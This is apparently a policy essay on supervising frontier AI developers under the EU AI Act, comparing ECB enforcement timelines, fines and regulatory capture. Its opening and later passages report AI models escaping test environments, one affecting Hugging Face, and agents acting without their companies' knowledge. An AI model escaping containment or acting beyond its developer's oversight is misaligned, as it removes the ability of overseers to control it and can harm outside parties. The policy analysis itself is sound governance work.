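The AI Office has moved quickly through the early steps. It sent the August requests three weeks after its powers took effect. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

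Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. So a regulator can't rely on incident reports alone, even from a company that reports everything it knows.

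Virkkunen described the requests as the first step and said a formal investigation might follow, though some news reports called the requests themselves an investigation. The Commission seems not to have fined any model provider by early December, which is unsurprising after four months.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The ECB checked banks' claims about themselves in its 2022 review.

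It is also disputed whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies may challenge this in court. Even if the Commission wins, the rules would apply only after a model has escaped, which is what they are meant to prevent.

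Voluntary arrangements could fill part of this gap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see how a company uses a model before release and check its claims about a trial while the trial is running. But they couldn't order the company to repeat the trial, and their independence would depend on whether the company can end the arrangement or edit what they publish.

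### Five years and twenty models

The ECB penalised ABANCA for an inadequate assessment almost five years after publishing its guide, whereas OpenAI released Astra 6.2 within three months of Astra. A developer that released an important model every three months would release about 20 in the time the ECB took to impose that penalty.

| Stage of the ABANCA case | Time taken | Releases in that time, at one every three months | How an AI regulator could shorten it |
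|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to first deadline | 28 months | About 9 | Start from the existing code of practice |
| Missed deadline to order | 8 months | 2 or 3 | Agree on the contents of an assessment in advance |
| Time allowed by the order | 4 months | 1 | Allow weeks, and require the work before release |
| Bank's delay | 2 months | 0 or 1 | Limit the release until the work is complete |
| End of breach to penalty | 17 months | 5 or 6 | Use a published scale of penalties |

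Much of the first stage is already over for AI, because developers have had the code since July 2025. A long last stage would be the hardest to justify. The Commission has to give a developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings, and it needs time to consider the reply and write a decision that will hold up in court. If the case concerns one missing document and a published scale sets the penalty, three or four months should be enough.

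The legal time limits put little pressure on the Commission to finish sooner. It has five years to fine a model provider, and the period restarts each time it takes a step such as requesting information, up to a limit of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar proposal for AI systems. Long limits stop companies from escaping a fine by dragging out a case, but they would also allow a fine some 40 models after the breach.

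A regulator could save more time by tying the assessment to the training run. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs well ahead, so the notice can come before the run ends. The developer could send its test plan with the notice, then send the results six weeks before release. The regulator would take two weeks to list the gaps, the developer would have two weeks to fill them, and the regulator would spend the last two checking the answers. If the developer tested the model while finishing it, the review might delay release very little.

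The EU has not adopted such a timetable, and it wouldn't suit every test. For slow tests, such as laboratory trials with novices, a regulator might have to accept results from an earlier model, along with quick tests of how the new one differs. It also shouldn't ask for a full assessment of every minor update. A short statement of what has changed would usually be enough, unless the model's abilities have passed a level agreed in advance.

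A deadline tied to a model's release would come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. California partly addresses this by requiring its largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a broader approach, in which the law would cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. The ECB similarly supervises the whole bank, without waiting for a particular loan. A duty on the company would apply throughout a training run, and the company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model for its own use.

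### Proposals for supervision, and objections

The legal scholar Peter Wills has made the most detailed case for supervising AI developers as governments supervise banks. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he describes supervision as the power to gather information combined with wide discretion over how to use it. In a shorter essay, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that this approach might best reduce the risks without stifling innovation. The biological example shows why discretion is useful. A fixed rule might require a trial with 200 people for every model, while a supervisor could ask for one only where the quick tests gave cause for concern.

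Bennett builds on this work in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. He argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough for a complex industry that changes quickly. He wants supervisors who follow one company continuously, get to know it well and have extensive rights to information. He sees the on-site inspectors people often imagine, like those at American nuclear power plants, as only one possible feature of this supervision. He considers finance a more instructive model, and the ECB's Joint Supervisory Teams are an example.

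Governments may be unable to hire enough experts, because AI developers pay far more. The 2026 amendments entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources", but only within the EU's normal budget procedure. There are few developers, so the problem is less serious than it would be for banks, and the AI Office can also appoint outside experts. The ECB funds its supervision with yearly fees from banks, and an AI regulator could charge developers in the same way. If a team of 100 specialists cost €25 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay €5 million. Finding 100 people with the right skills who don't already work for a developer would be harder than raising the money.

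That leads to the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it supervises. Bennett treats this as the main problem with the model. An author at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience writes that AI companies are prominent in the debate about their own regulation and have a clear conflict of interest. Close supervision may make capture worse, since a supervisor who spends years with one company may adopt its view of what is reasonable and hope to work there later.

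Regulators can reduce the danger by moving staff between companies, limiting the jobs they can take afterwards, and seeking advice from academics and civil society. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible rule that stops short of a strict ban, which could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. Wills acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability, though he thinks they often use it well. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help outsiders judge whether they have done so in a particular case.

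Another objection is that supervision would produce paperwork instead of safety. The ECB's experience partly supports this, since its climate work changed banks' procedures far more than their capital. An AI regulator can answer the objection better than the ECB could, because it can test the model. If a developer claims that its filters stop people from getting help making a virus, experts can try to get past them. The regulator should choose a few claims that matter to the release decision and check them thoroughly.

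Penalties may also be too small to matter. Suppose a developer earns €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day. At the rate Crédit Agricole paid, about 0.15% of daily revenue, it would owe €150,000 a day, or about €11 million for a 75-day delay. At 5% of daily revenue, it would owe €375 million for the same delay. The highest fine for a model provider would be about €1.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. California's $1 million is less than the developer earns in 15 minutes.

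A fine of a billion euros is a serious threat, but the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for an inadequate document, and a company that expects to lose customers to a rival may prefer to pay. The power to restrict a release would influence such a company more than the fine. A complete ban would often be too harsh a response to an unfinished assessment. A regulator with that power could instead let the developer in the biological example offer the model to vetted laboratories while the developer runs a larger trial, and delay the general release until the results are available.
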